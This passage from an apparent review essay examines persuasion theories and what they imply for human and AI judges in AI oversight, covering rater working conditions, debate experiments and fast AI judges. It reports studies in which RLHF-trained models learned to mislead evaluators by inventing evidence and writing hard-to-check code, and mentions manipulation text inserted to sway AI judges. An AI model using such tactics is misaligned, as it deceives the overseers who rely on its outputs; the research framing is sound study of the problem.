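| Ebersole and colleagues | 1,219 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

If the true effect is about 0.6, a study the size of the original would detect it only about 40% of the time. A study would need roughly 310 people to have an 80% chance. Most of the experiments described so far had fewer than 200, so a failure to find such an effect in one of them would be weak evidence against it, and those that did find one may have overestimated its size.

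The FORRT replication database entry *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records the Many Labs 3 outcome as "mixed". That label is reasonable because strong arguments still did better but the theory's own prediction failed.

This dispute concerns need for cognition, a personality trait, so it is not a direct test of whether a personal stake, more time or better knowledge makes people respond more to arguments. Neither the replication nor the follow-up varied a cue, and Carpenter's analysis also concerned argument quality. They therefore give little support to the prediction that matters most for a rushed rater, that cues gain influence as people scrutinize arguments less.

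The claim that scrutiny produces more durable opinions has also had problems. Lindenberger tried to test separately how resistance to later persuasion is affected by how much people actually think about a message and how much they believe they have thought about it. The studies found no clear evidence that the two play separate roles. The effects of perceived thinking were marginal and opposite to the prediction, though the manipulations may have been too weak.

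### What makes an argument strong

The experimenters define a strong argument as one that evokes favourable thoughts in careful readers, so even a large and reliable effect of argument quality wouldn't show that scrutiny favours true claims.

O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this definition makes part of the theory true by definition. He compared the finding that careful readers prefer strong arguments to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. If careful readers responded equally well to strong and weak arguments, researchers would conclude that they had chosen bad arguments or hadn't got people to think.

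The objection holds for careful readers. But the definition doesn't guarantee that careless readers will respond less to the same difference, so that part of the prediction can fail, as it did in Many Labs 3.

A second problem is that arguments can differ in quality in more than one way. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) distinguish how likely a proposal is to have some consequence from how desirable that consequence would be. An argument that exams will raise starting salaries can fail because exams don't raise salaries, or because students don't care about salaries. When Areni and Lutz had people rate Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments, the strong and weak ones differed in desirability but not in likelihood.

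*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*, a 2002 conference paper, checked the same material against independent standards.

In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges, one a lecturer in argumentation, asked a fixed set of questions about each of the 18 arguments, such as whether something else could explain the claimed result. Their answers identified a weakness 25% of the time for the weak arguments and 3% of the time for the strong ones. The weak arguments were worse on both likelihood and desirability, but Areni and Lutz's readers apparently hadn't noticed the flaws in likelihood.

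The same paper reports an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen, who read about a proposed oral exam. The exam was due either at their own university the next year or at another one in about ten years. Every version of the text listed the same three benefits, but in some versions the evidence for them was flawed. In one, grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. Another relied on a teacher's word that the exam had improved teachers.

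The flaws had no detectable effect on opinions, even among students who might have to take the exam. Only two of the 302 thoughts the students listed mentioned a flaw.

With 15 readers per version, the experiment would probably have missed any effect on opinions smaller than about one standard deviation. The difference in how involved the two groups felt was also small (p < .05 on a one-sided test, but about .07 on a two-sided one). The thoughts that students listed are stronger evidence. Only half of the students read a flawed version, but two mentions of the flaws are still very few, given that the researchers had tried to make them visible in pilot tests.

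Other evidence also suggests that much of an argument's persuasiveness comes from how desirable its consequences are. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, varied likelihood and desirability separately and found that texts with more desirable consequences were more persuasive. Still, people also notice other flaws. Experiments in several countries have found that, on average, people are more likely to accept arguments that meet independent standards.

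This is a serious limitation for AI oversight. A rater checking whether two medicines are safe together has to judge how likely a claim is to be true. If careful readers in the classic experiments rejected weak arguments mostly because the promised benefits were unappealing, those experiments overstate how much extra care would help the rater.

Even when people are explicitly asked to evaluate arguments, they may not judge them mainly on quality. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments in which people's existing beliefs affected their evaluations more than the quality of the arguments did. A rater may be more likely to have such beliefs about an answer on immigration than about one on an obscure drug interaction.

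### When the number of arguments is a cue

In her first experiment, Chaiken compared six arguments with two and treated the difference as one of content. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's chapter lists the number of arguments among the cues people can use without much thought, but it also treats the amount of strong argument in Chaiken's experiment as content.

The number of reasons can work either way, as in Petty and Cacioppo's imagined cigarette advertisement, which could explain the apparent inconsistency. Researchers can tell which is happening by varying both the number and the quality of the arguments. Simply Psychology describes a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo that did this. Extra arguments helped persuade people with a stake in the issue only if the arguments were strong. For people without a stake, extra arguments helped almost regardless of quality, so these people were probably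 responding to the number itself.

That result makes Chaiken's interpretation plausible, since her extra arguments had more effect on the students with more at stake, although the difference between her groups wasn't reliable. To show that raters use an AI answer's length as a cue, researchers would have to pad the answer without adding information, much as Wood and colleagues did with their arguments about the environment.

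### One process or two

Objections to the two-route account go back at least to Stiff's *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, which compared the ELM with a rival based on Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention. In that theory, attention capacity increases as a task becomes more demanding, so a person might be able to consider the arguments and the source together.

Kruglanski and Thompson go further with their unimodel, which proposes that there is only one process. On their account, a person who trusts an expert and a person who examines an argument are both reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. The first thinks, "If an expert says so, it's probably true, and an expert says so." The second thinks, "If exams raised grades elsewhere, they will probably raise them here, and they did raise them elsewhere." The evidence differs in how hard it is to process and how relevant it seems.

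Kruglanski and Thompson argue that the earlier experiments mixed up the type of information with how hard it was to process. The arguments tended to be long and complex, while the cues were short and simple. People who weren't trying hard may have relied on the speaker's credentials only because that information was easy to process.

The table shows how the two accounts differ for a judge of the medicines question. The middle column is based on the assumption that arguments always work through scrutiny and source information always works as a cue.

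| Information | Whose verdict it affects most, if its type matters | Whose verdict it affects most, if its difficulty matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label "specialist medical system" | Judges who think little | Judges who think little |
| A long record of the system's past accuracy | Judges who think little | Judges who think hard |
| One sentence quoting a warning on the packet | Judges who think hard | Judges who think little |
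| A calculation of how fast the body clears the drug | Judges who think hard | Judges who think hard |

The usual persuasion experiment tests only the conditions in the first and last rows, where the two theories predict the same result. To tell the theories apart, researchers need source information that is hard to process or arguments that are easy to process.

Kruglanski and Thompson used the first approach. According to Simply Psychology, they argue that an expert's résumé several pages long takes effort to evaluate and sways only people who are thinking hard. They also argue that many studies made the cues less relevant than the arguments, and that the difference between the routes tends to disappear when cues and arguments are equally relevant.

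The razor experiment also fits this account, because its arguments were so easy to judge that even students with no stake responded to their quality.

Defenders of the ELM reply that readers can use a résumé in different ways. A tired patient might rely on a doctor's title as a shortcut, but someone about to have major surgery might study the doctor's record. The ELM has always allowed source information to count as an argument when it bears on the merits, so the résumé result refutes only the strict version in the table's middle column.

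This reply saves the ELM, but it also makes the two theories much harder to distinguish. If anything can be a cue or an argument, depending on how people use it, the ELM's remaining claim is that using something as a cue is a different kind of thinking from using it as an argument. Changes in people's opinions may not show whether that is true. The unimodel can be defended in a similar way. If arguments and source information still had different effects after researchers had matched their length and difficulty, its supporters could say that the two weren't equally relevant. Relevance depends on what each reader already believes, so researchers can't match it perfectly.

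### Can the ELM be wrong?

A broader problem is that the ELM gives a variable so many possible roles that the theory can explain almost any result afterwards. If a credential has no effect on a judge, for example, a defender of the theory can say that she may have focused on the arguments.

How researchers measure scrutiny often makes this worse. As Simply Psychology points out, they usually infer how much people thought from how strongly argument quality affected them, which is the effect scrutiny is supposed to explain.

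In a 2019 study by Kim and Dennis, readers were less likely to believe social-media articles from sources with low ratings, and they favoured articles that matched their existing beliefs. Simply Psychology attributes the first result to a cue working under low scrutiny and the second to biased scrutiny. These explanations may be right, but the results alone don't show that readers thought little about the ratings and more about the articles.

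In the ELM's defence, each level of thinking allows only some of these roles. If researchers decide beforehand how much a group will think, and check this with a measure other than the group's opinions, their results can contradict the theory.

It can also make surprising predictions. In a 2003 experiment, Briñol and Petty had people nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test some headphones. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive but weak ones less persuasive. If nodding were just a cue to agree, it should have helped both. They explained the result by self-validation, meaning that nodding made people more confident in their own thoughts, including their objections to the weak arguments.

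In Carpenter's analysis, ratings of how strong the experimental manipulations were did not reliably predict the size of the effect. If the ratings were accurate, a stronger manipulation of scrutiny should have made argument quality matter more. The ratings may have been crude, but the theory needs to pass independent checks of this kind.

In the Many Labs 3 dispute, Luttrell and his co-authors blamed a failed replication on its procedure. That kind of explanation can protect a theory from any evidence, but they rightly tested theirs. The follow-up found the effect the theory predicted but couldn't confirm that the procedure had made the difference, so it supported the theory better than it supported their explanation.

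Most experiments also compare only two levels of scrutiny, although the ELM describes a continuum. The theory gives little guidance about people in the middle, on whom both the arguments and the cues should have some influence. A rater with a few minutes and a modest interest in getting the answer right is probably one of them.

### How much presentation matters

A feature's effect on people may be too small or too variable to matter, even if a theory correctly predicts its direction. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices about how to write a message, such as whether to tell a story and whether to mention the other side.

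The average effect was typically a correlation of about 0.10. With an effect of that size, a person who reads the better version will be more persuaded than a person who reads the worse one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at how much the effects varied, and their prediction intervals included effects in both directions. A prediction interval gives a plausible range for the effect in the next study, while a confidence interval gives one for the average effect. If, to use invented numbers, the average correlation were 0.10 and the true effect varied between settings with a standard deviation of 0.10, the prediction interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.30, and the version that is usually better would do worse in about one setting in six.

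Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken took into account several conditions under which a message design choice should work, the effects stayed small and the prediction intervals still included zero. The dual-process theories try to specify conditions of this kind.

The review doesn't cover source credentials or show how persuasive a message is overall, since two versions can both be very persuasive and hardly differ. But it is a good reason not to assume that a style cue that swayed readers of health leaflets will also sway people rating AI answers, or that any effect will be in the same direction.

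It is less reassuring about training. Someone designing a leaflet has to choose a style in advance, and that style may not work on the audience. Training on raters' verdicts can reinforce whichever features happen to sway those raters, even if the features have no reliable effect on people in general.

### What remains if there is only one process

The predictions about a judge's limits don't require two processes. The unimodel also predicts that when a judge has too little time or knowledge to use a difficult piece of information, it will have less influence on her verdict and easier information will have more. It would explain the PCB trial in the same way, since a famous university is easier to assess than complex testimony.

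The idea that people stop weighing evidence when they feel sure enough also still holds, because a judge can work through evidence from easiest to hardest and stop at any point. The idea that an early impression can bias how she reads an unclear step holds too, because her earlier conclusions become part of the evidence she reasons from.

This changes which interventions should work. If credentials sway a rushed rater because they are easy to use, hiding them may lead her to rely on the next easiest cue, such as a confident opening sentence. Making the decisive evidence easy to use would help more. A rater who would never check a page of pharmacology might still notice a single sentence quoting the warning on the packet.

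In AI debate, this would favor the side whose point is easier to grasp. Sometimes that will be the correct side, when its debater can quote the warning. But "these medicines have no known interaction" is also short and simple, and if it is false, explaining why may take a paragraph that the judge can't follow.

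## Paid human raters and human debate judges

Press reports and job advertisements suggest that real raters work under much the same limits as the rater in the medicines example. However, the reports rely mostly on workers with complaints, and the advertisements come from companies trying to recruit.

### Pay, time and instructions

Google's raters have had the most coverage. Goreja (2025), relaying a report in WIRED, describes contractors who rate, rewrite and test answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search engine. Google hires them through outside firms such as GlobalLogic, and in 2023 it began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees. Raters employed through subcontractors earn $18 to $22 an hour and those hired directly earn $28 to $32, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). There are up to 12,000 workers across seven to ten contractors,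 according to one estimate in The Nation (2025).

An advanced degree improves a rater's ability only in the subjects it covers. A super rater with a doctorate in history would have the same trouble with the medicines question as anyone else.

Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that raters for Gemini, then called Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes to assess an answer and earned as little as $14 an hour. Google expected them to grade some answers from their current knowledge or a quick web search. Google cautioned in its own document that the answers might often misrepresent the evidence or add to it.

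Timers are still in use. Revature's advertisement for an *Entry Level Super Rater*, which closed in April 2026, describes a job in which all activity is on a timer. Claru, a company that supplies training data, advertises batches of 20 to 50 answers that typically take 60 to 90 minutes. If the small batches take an hour and the large ones an hour and a half, a rater has about two to three minutes per answer. In that time she has to score it on several dimensions, explain any score that isn't obvious and catch errors that a quick read would miss.

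In a survey by CWA, an American trade union, more than half of the data workers who get an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. These are workers' impressions, and a union has an interest in publicising bad conditions. But lack of time and lack of training are separate limits on workers' ability, and longer deadlines would fix only the lack of time.

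Instructions to raters can also introduce a style cue. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man who started at $15 an hour evaluating AI answers for correctness, conciseness and suitability. Asking for conciseness may counter a preference for longer answers. But a rater can see which answer is shorter without checking whether either is correct, so she may rely on brevity as a cue instead of length.

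### What the checks reward

Much less is public about whether raters learn which of their verdicts were right. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a Business Insider report describes a contractor whom Uber dismissed from AI-training work after about a week, in an email that gave no reason. Others found out each week whether they would get any hours. These workers had a strong motive to please whoever allocated the work, and the dismissed contractor got no useful feedback.

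Some companies check raters against each other. Claru expects a kappa above 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its raters score answers on several dimensions, but the problem with this check is easiest to see when raters only choose between two answers.

If the two answers are chosen equally often overall, a kappa of 0.75 means that two raters agree on 87.5% of pairs. Raters whose mistakes are independent would each have to be right about 93% of the time to agree that often. Raters who always choose the longer answer agree 100% of the time, even if the longer answer is right only half the time. On hard questions, raters can therefore pass the check much more easily by relying on a shared cue than by reading carefully.

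An agreement check can also penalise the rater who finds the mistake. Suppose 70% of her colleagues prefer the long, wrong answer about the medicines. She will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time if she chooses the correct answer, and 70% of the time if she goes along with the majority. Claru also offers accuracy bonuses, which would help if "accurate" means matching a verified answer, but not if it means matching the majority.

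*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) offers a way to decide how many raters each item needs, given that people disagree. Adding raters gives a better picture of that disagreement, but it can't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them make.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why such mistakes might be common. They propose that a rater's preferences depend on her state while she works, so the preference data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) record an average over states. Many raters working under the same pressure could then share a bias that doesn't average out.

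Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with stress and distress, but the same reasoning applies to hurry. Suppose raters choose the long, wrong answer 40% of the time when they have enough time and 60% of the time when they are rushed, and they are rushed for three-quarters of their verdicts. The wrong answer then wins 55% of the time, and collecting more verdicts only makes the estimate of that 55% more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their argument as a hypothesis and an audit plan, and they haven't tested it on raters.

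Suppose the earlier 900-word answer contains one error, equally likely to be anywhere in the text, and the rater reads 240 words a minute. She reaches the error 80% of the time in three minutes, but only 48% of the time in 1.8 minutes. The theories therefore predict that length and a confident tone will influence her more under the shorter limit, and that moving the error to the first paragraph will reduce the difference. They also predict that a bonus for agreement will push verdicts towards the answer with the popular cue. A bonus for matching verified answers should push verdicts away from that answer when it is wrong, but only among raters who can find the error.

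A developer could test all of this by randomly assigning time limits and bonuses. Outsiders would struggle to do so with existing datasets because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, these usually lack records of time on task or workload.

### Confident answers and convincing mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how assertiveness, a style cue, affects people rating AI answers. They had language models write answers that were more or less assertive, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared these marks with more careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were more assertive. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores.

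The theories would predict this for people with limited time and knowledge, but Hosking et al. varied the tone of the answers, not the raters' time or motivation. Their results show that the cue had an effect, but not that more scrutiny would have weakened it. More time would help if the assertive tone stopped crowdworkers from checking, but not if it made false statements look true even when they checked.

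They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately assertive. Wen and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of such training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs.

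Wen and colleagues gave all of the evaluators a time limit and varied whether the output came from a model before or after training. The study therefore supports the concern that training can exploit a judge's limits, but it doesn't show that a tighter time limit would make the problem worse or that a looser one would cure it.

Given what the models learned, extra time alone is less likely to be enough. On the reading questions, they learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for the wrong answer. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the kinds of error people usually look for. Closer reading may not expose invented evidence unless the reader can check the source, while hard-to-read code takes more effort to check.

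In the missing experiment, researchers would give groups of people three, ten or thirty minutes to judge the same outputs and see whether the extra acceptance of wrong answers disappears with more time. They would need both people who can check the answers and people who can't.

### Ratings that change and choices that nobody remembers

The 2026 studies examine whether ratings measure a settled preference. In two datasets, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared scores that the same person gave to the same or similar material. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, about 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

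In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, their scores for two prompts differed by more than 30 points in about 36% of comparisons. But more than half of those comparisons involved prompts that differed in meaning, so some of the differences were justified. For prompts that mean the same thing, the fairer figure is about 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

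Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content. This suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them, but passing an attention check takes much less effort than comparing two technical answers. The researchers didn't vary time or motivation, so their data can't separate people who rushed from people who thought carefully and had no settled view.

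Ratings can be unstable without being driven by cues. A reply to "Hello" offers nothing to scrutinise, and random variation in scores partly averages out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency skews scores in one direction, since less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful. Leaving those raters out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

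If people form preferences while answering, the way a developer asks the question should change those preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that it does, at least when people compare routes taken by a vehicle in a game. Displaying extra calculations, training people in a method of comparison and rewording the question all changed which routes they preferred. One of the methods taught didn't carry over to a new game, possibly because it was too tiring. Fatigue could also make detailed guidelines fail at the end of a long batch.

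In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty paid participants chose the better AI answer from each pair they saw, then explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

In one case, a participant had chosen an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the answers were swapped, the participant praised the other one, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, as specific and accurate. Explanations of swapped choices were about as long as explanations of genuine choices and took about as long to write.

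Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that people missed. The interval is probably too narrow, because each of the 50 participants had four swaps and 39 people missed all four. The page also showed one answer with no label, so participants had to remember the text they had picked. Some may have read both answers carefully and then trusted the page over their memory. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire. Wu didn't vary time or motivation, so the result is compatible with low scrutiny but isn't evidence of it.

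Wu's figure casts doubt on written justifications, which employers like Claru ask for. If someone can fluently defend an answer she rejected, a sensible explanation is poor evidence that she examined the arguments before choosing. The figure doesn't mean that 91% of verdicts are worthless, because the swap came after participants had made their choice, and real rating platforms don't swap answers.

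Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual accuracy measure by less than one point, although the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers had already narrowed. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which answer people preferred, yet the model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean data, but Wu labels the two figures differently, so they may not be the same kind of correlation. A reward model trained on noisy verdicts may therefore give longer answers higher scores even if the raters have no preference for length.

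Which labels were wrong also mattered. The model learned almost nothing when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference did much less harm. A cue may be most likely to decide a human verdict when the difference is small, but Wu reversed these labels artificially and didn't check whether a cue would have reversed the same ones.

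### Human judges with more and less time

In debate, an opponent can do some of the checking for the judge. Three sets of experiments used hard questions about long stories that the judge hadn't read in full, so they give a rough idea of what happens when the judge is better able to examine the arguments.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer questions about a story under strict time limits, with one written argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, although short passages that other people had selected from the story did. Adding a round of counterarguments in a follow-up study didn't help either.

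In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges had ample time and could question the debaters, who supported their claims with quotations from the story. These judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was correct half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters and marked which quotations really appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments.

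It is tempting to conclude that debate works once judges have enough time to follow it. But time was only one of many differences.

| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who argued | People, in writing | People, in a live exchange | Language models |
| Rounds | One, or two in the follow-up | Several, until the judge stopped | Three in the standard format |
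| Evidence | Passages selected from the story | Quotations from the story | Quotations checked against the story |
| Comparison | No arguments | One adviser, right half the time | No arguments |
| Accuracy with debate | No reliable improvement | 84%, against 74% | 88%, against 60% |

The 10-point and 28-point gains aren't comparable, because a single adviser who is wrong half the time can mislead a judge who would have done better alone. The studies also recruited different judges and gave them different amounts of practice.

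In the first study, the selected passages helped people who had little time, but the arguments didn't. This is arguably the study's most informative result, and it is what one would expect if the ease of using evidence matters more than whether someone has built a case around it. Michael's and Khan's judges also got quotations they could use directly, so the later successes may owe as much to better evidence as to more time. Running the same debates with and without the quotations, under short and long time limits, could test this.

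### Judges who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people based on their views about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical of them. Each person judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They did this before and after hearing from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In some sessions, two copies of the model debated the claim for three rounds. In others, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The judges could ask questions in both formats, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

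Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with a single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views ended up 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but only about half of that gap came from debate improving their accuracy, and the rest came from the single adviser reducing it. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .2).

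In the study by Rahman and colleagues, when a single adviser contradicted a judge, judges who had been right switched to the wrong answer about half the time, and judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer about three-quarters of the time. These figures suggest that judges gave in too readily, although Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement from a single adviser often triggered resistance. Judges switched more often when the adviser was correct, so the content of the arguments had some effect.

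The study is weaker evidence about biased judges than its design suggests. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right in 64.2% of debate sessions and sceptics in 62.0%. A judge's general attitude to COVID-19 was a poor predictor of how well they would judge these particular claims, so debate had little bias to correct. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

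Even after a debate, the judges' confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts to trust. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Someone who said "70% sure" every time and was right 70% of the time would do better, at 0.21. A developer who kept only the confident verdicts might therefore gain little.

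The researchers varied the format but did not vary the judges' time or stakes. In debate, the judge always saw a case for the correct answer, while the single adviser argued for it only about half the time. Judges could therefore have benefited simply from always seeing the better evidence. A third group that read both cases without an exchange between the debaters would show how much the exchange contributes.

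### Persuasion without a model of the listener

A debater who understood what the judge knows and wants, an ability called theory of mind, could choose the arguments most likely to persuade her. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much this ability matters by comparing human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, in a game about policy proposals.

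The persuader knows everything about three proposals and wants the listener to choose a particular one. The listener knows only some of the facts. She prefers a second proposal at first, but would prefer the third if she had all the facts. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others. In half the conditions, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the rest, the persuader has to ask or guess.

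The first listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts. The second group were people playing a role with assigned values, and the third were people acting on their own values. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

| Listener | o3, listener's mind hidden | People, listener's mind hidden | o3, listener's mind visible | People, listener's mind visible |
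| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to find out what the listener knew and wanted. It did at least as well as human persuaders against people, while asking few questions and disclosing many facts. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning around the listener's mind. They acknowledge that it could have failed with the program for other reasons, such as poor multi-step planning. The 94% is also weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 18 games.

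They then use the ELM to explain the result. They suggest that tailoring a case to the listener should work best on someone who takes the central route. Stock arguments and a large amount of information may be enough to persuade someone on the peripheral route, which they describe as people's default. They predict that human persuaders might beat o3 when the listener thinks hard.

The experiments don't test this interpretation of the results. Moore and colleagues recorded which proposal people chose, how many facts the persuader disclosed and how many questions it asked. They didn't measure how closely listeners examined the messages, and they didn't vary the listeners' time or stakes, the quality of the arguments, or any cue. They leave varying the listener's route to future work.

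Another difficulty for the ELM explanation is that facts about a proposal are arguments, so a listener who weighs them is on the central route, even if the persuader would have given anyone the same facts. The number of facts becomes a cue only if she is impressed by how many there are.

The role-playing listeners don't look especially careless either. Compared with what the program would have chosen given the same disclosures, they almost never picked an option that was worse for them, and in 19% of games they picked a better one. They did choose the persuader's proposal much more often than the program would have. But the program stuck with its first choice whenever two proposals were equally good, while a person could break the tie in the persuader's favour without losing anything. The researchers had also told listeners to listen to the other player.

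Listeners could still miss out on the bonus because of what the persuader left out. They earned a dollar whenever they chose the best option for their assigned values, yet their bonus averaged nine cents. If "best" means best given all the facts, a listener could reason well about everything she was told and still choose the wrong option. Scrutinizing the persuader's messages more closely wouldn't necessarily help her, but an opponent who supplied the missing facts might.

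Researchers could test the ELM explanation by adding facts that are true but irrelevant to listeners' values, then varying how much time listeners have and how much a good choice is worth to them. If the number of facts works as a cue, the irrelevant facts should persuade hurried listeners with little at stake and have much less effect on listeners with the time and motivation to weigh them.

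## Fast AI judges and the effect of added reasoning

A developer can set how much a language model judge reasons before it gives a verdict, while nobody can control a person's thinking that directly. Language models should therefore be good subjects for testing how scrutiny affects verdicts, as long as the theories' terms still apply when the judge is a model.

### What ability and motivation could mean for a model

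A human rater's ability to evaluate an argument has rough counterparts in an AI judge. Her knowledge corresponds to the capability the model gained in training, and the amount she has to read corresponds to the length of the input. The time she has corresponds to the reasoning text the model writes before its verdict.

The comparison with time makes practical sense because language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, that they read or write. A model that has to answer immediately can't work through a long calculation. If it can write first, it can record an intermediate result, such as how quickly the body clears one of the two medicines, and use it in the next step. But more writing won't supply a fact about either medicine that the model never learned.

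Motivation has no clear counterpart in an AI judge. A bored human rater skims to avoid effort, but a model doesn't save effort for its own sake. Telling a model that a patient will act on its verdict might change the verdict, but so might any other change to its instructions. How much a model reasons typically depends on its training and settings, as Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*.

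A developer can instead set the HSM's sufficiency threshold, the level of confidence that counts as enough, outside the model. A cheap model judges every pair and passes those where its confidence is below the threshold to an expensive one.

### A prediction and an analogy

Researchers would test the theories' prediction about ability by varying a model's reasoning budget, the quality of the arguments and a cue in the same experiment. A larger budget should make argument quality matter more and, at least under the ELM, make the cue matter less.

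Neither persuasion theory implies that a judge that reasons more should be less biased, since a model can reason at length without examining the arguments. That prediction comes from an analogy with human thinking that studies of reasoning models often start from. Psychologists commonly divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In the analogy, a model that answers at once resembles System 1, and one that reasons first resembles System 2.

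A model may also follow cues for a different reason than people do. It could prefer long answers because its training rewarded them, and that preference could persist however much reasoning it writes. Halimeh and colleagues use the dual-process analogy but call it "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning it describes how models behave, not how they compute.

### How a fast AI judge gives its verdict

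The simplest fast AI judge is an ordinary language model instructed to output only a verdict. A decision model instead receives the question, the two answers and a fixed set of options, and calculates a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text.

One way to get these probabilities is to take the model's raw scores for the labels "A" and "B" and convert them:

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

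Here a and b are the two scores. If a is 2 and b is 1, the model gives A a probability of about 73%. Subramanian (2026) used this method in *To Jev or Not to Jev* to turn a general language model into a judge for comparison.

The order of the answers can affect the result, so developers often ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the results. If the long answer about the medicines gets 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its average is 60%.

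Subramanian tested 14 decision models, including TypeSafe's Jev, against judges that write their verdicts. The decision models' main attraction is that they are cheaper and faster. Choosing the best of 16 answers with Jev cost about half a cent per question, including a reference answer written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Having GPT-5.6 reason about each answer cost about eight cents per question. On a laptop, the small decision model Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds per request, while a language model of the same size took a median of 117 seconds to reason to a verdict.

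Jev's probabilities were off by about two percentage points on average, compared with four to nine for the judges that wrote theirs out. This accuracy makes it practical to pass only the doubtful pairs to a second model. On one benchmark, sending 17% of pairs from a decision model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same accuracy as having Opus judge all of them. On another, Jev passed on no pairs at the threshold chosen in advance, so a developer can't assume that the same threshold will work on new material. If a cue made the first model confident in a wrong answer, that pair wouldn't reach the second.

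### Fast judges differ greatly from each other

The table shows results for some of these judges. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers in which one is correct. The middle column, from another benchmark, shows how much less accurate each judge is when the worse answer is more elaborate than when the better answer is. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts that changed when Subramanian inserted text addressing the judge into the wrong answer.

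| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Points lost to elaborate wrong answers | Correct verdicts reversed by manipulation |
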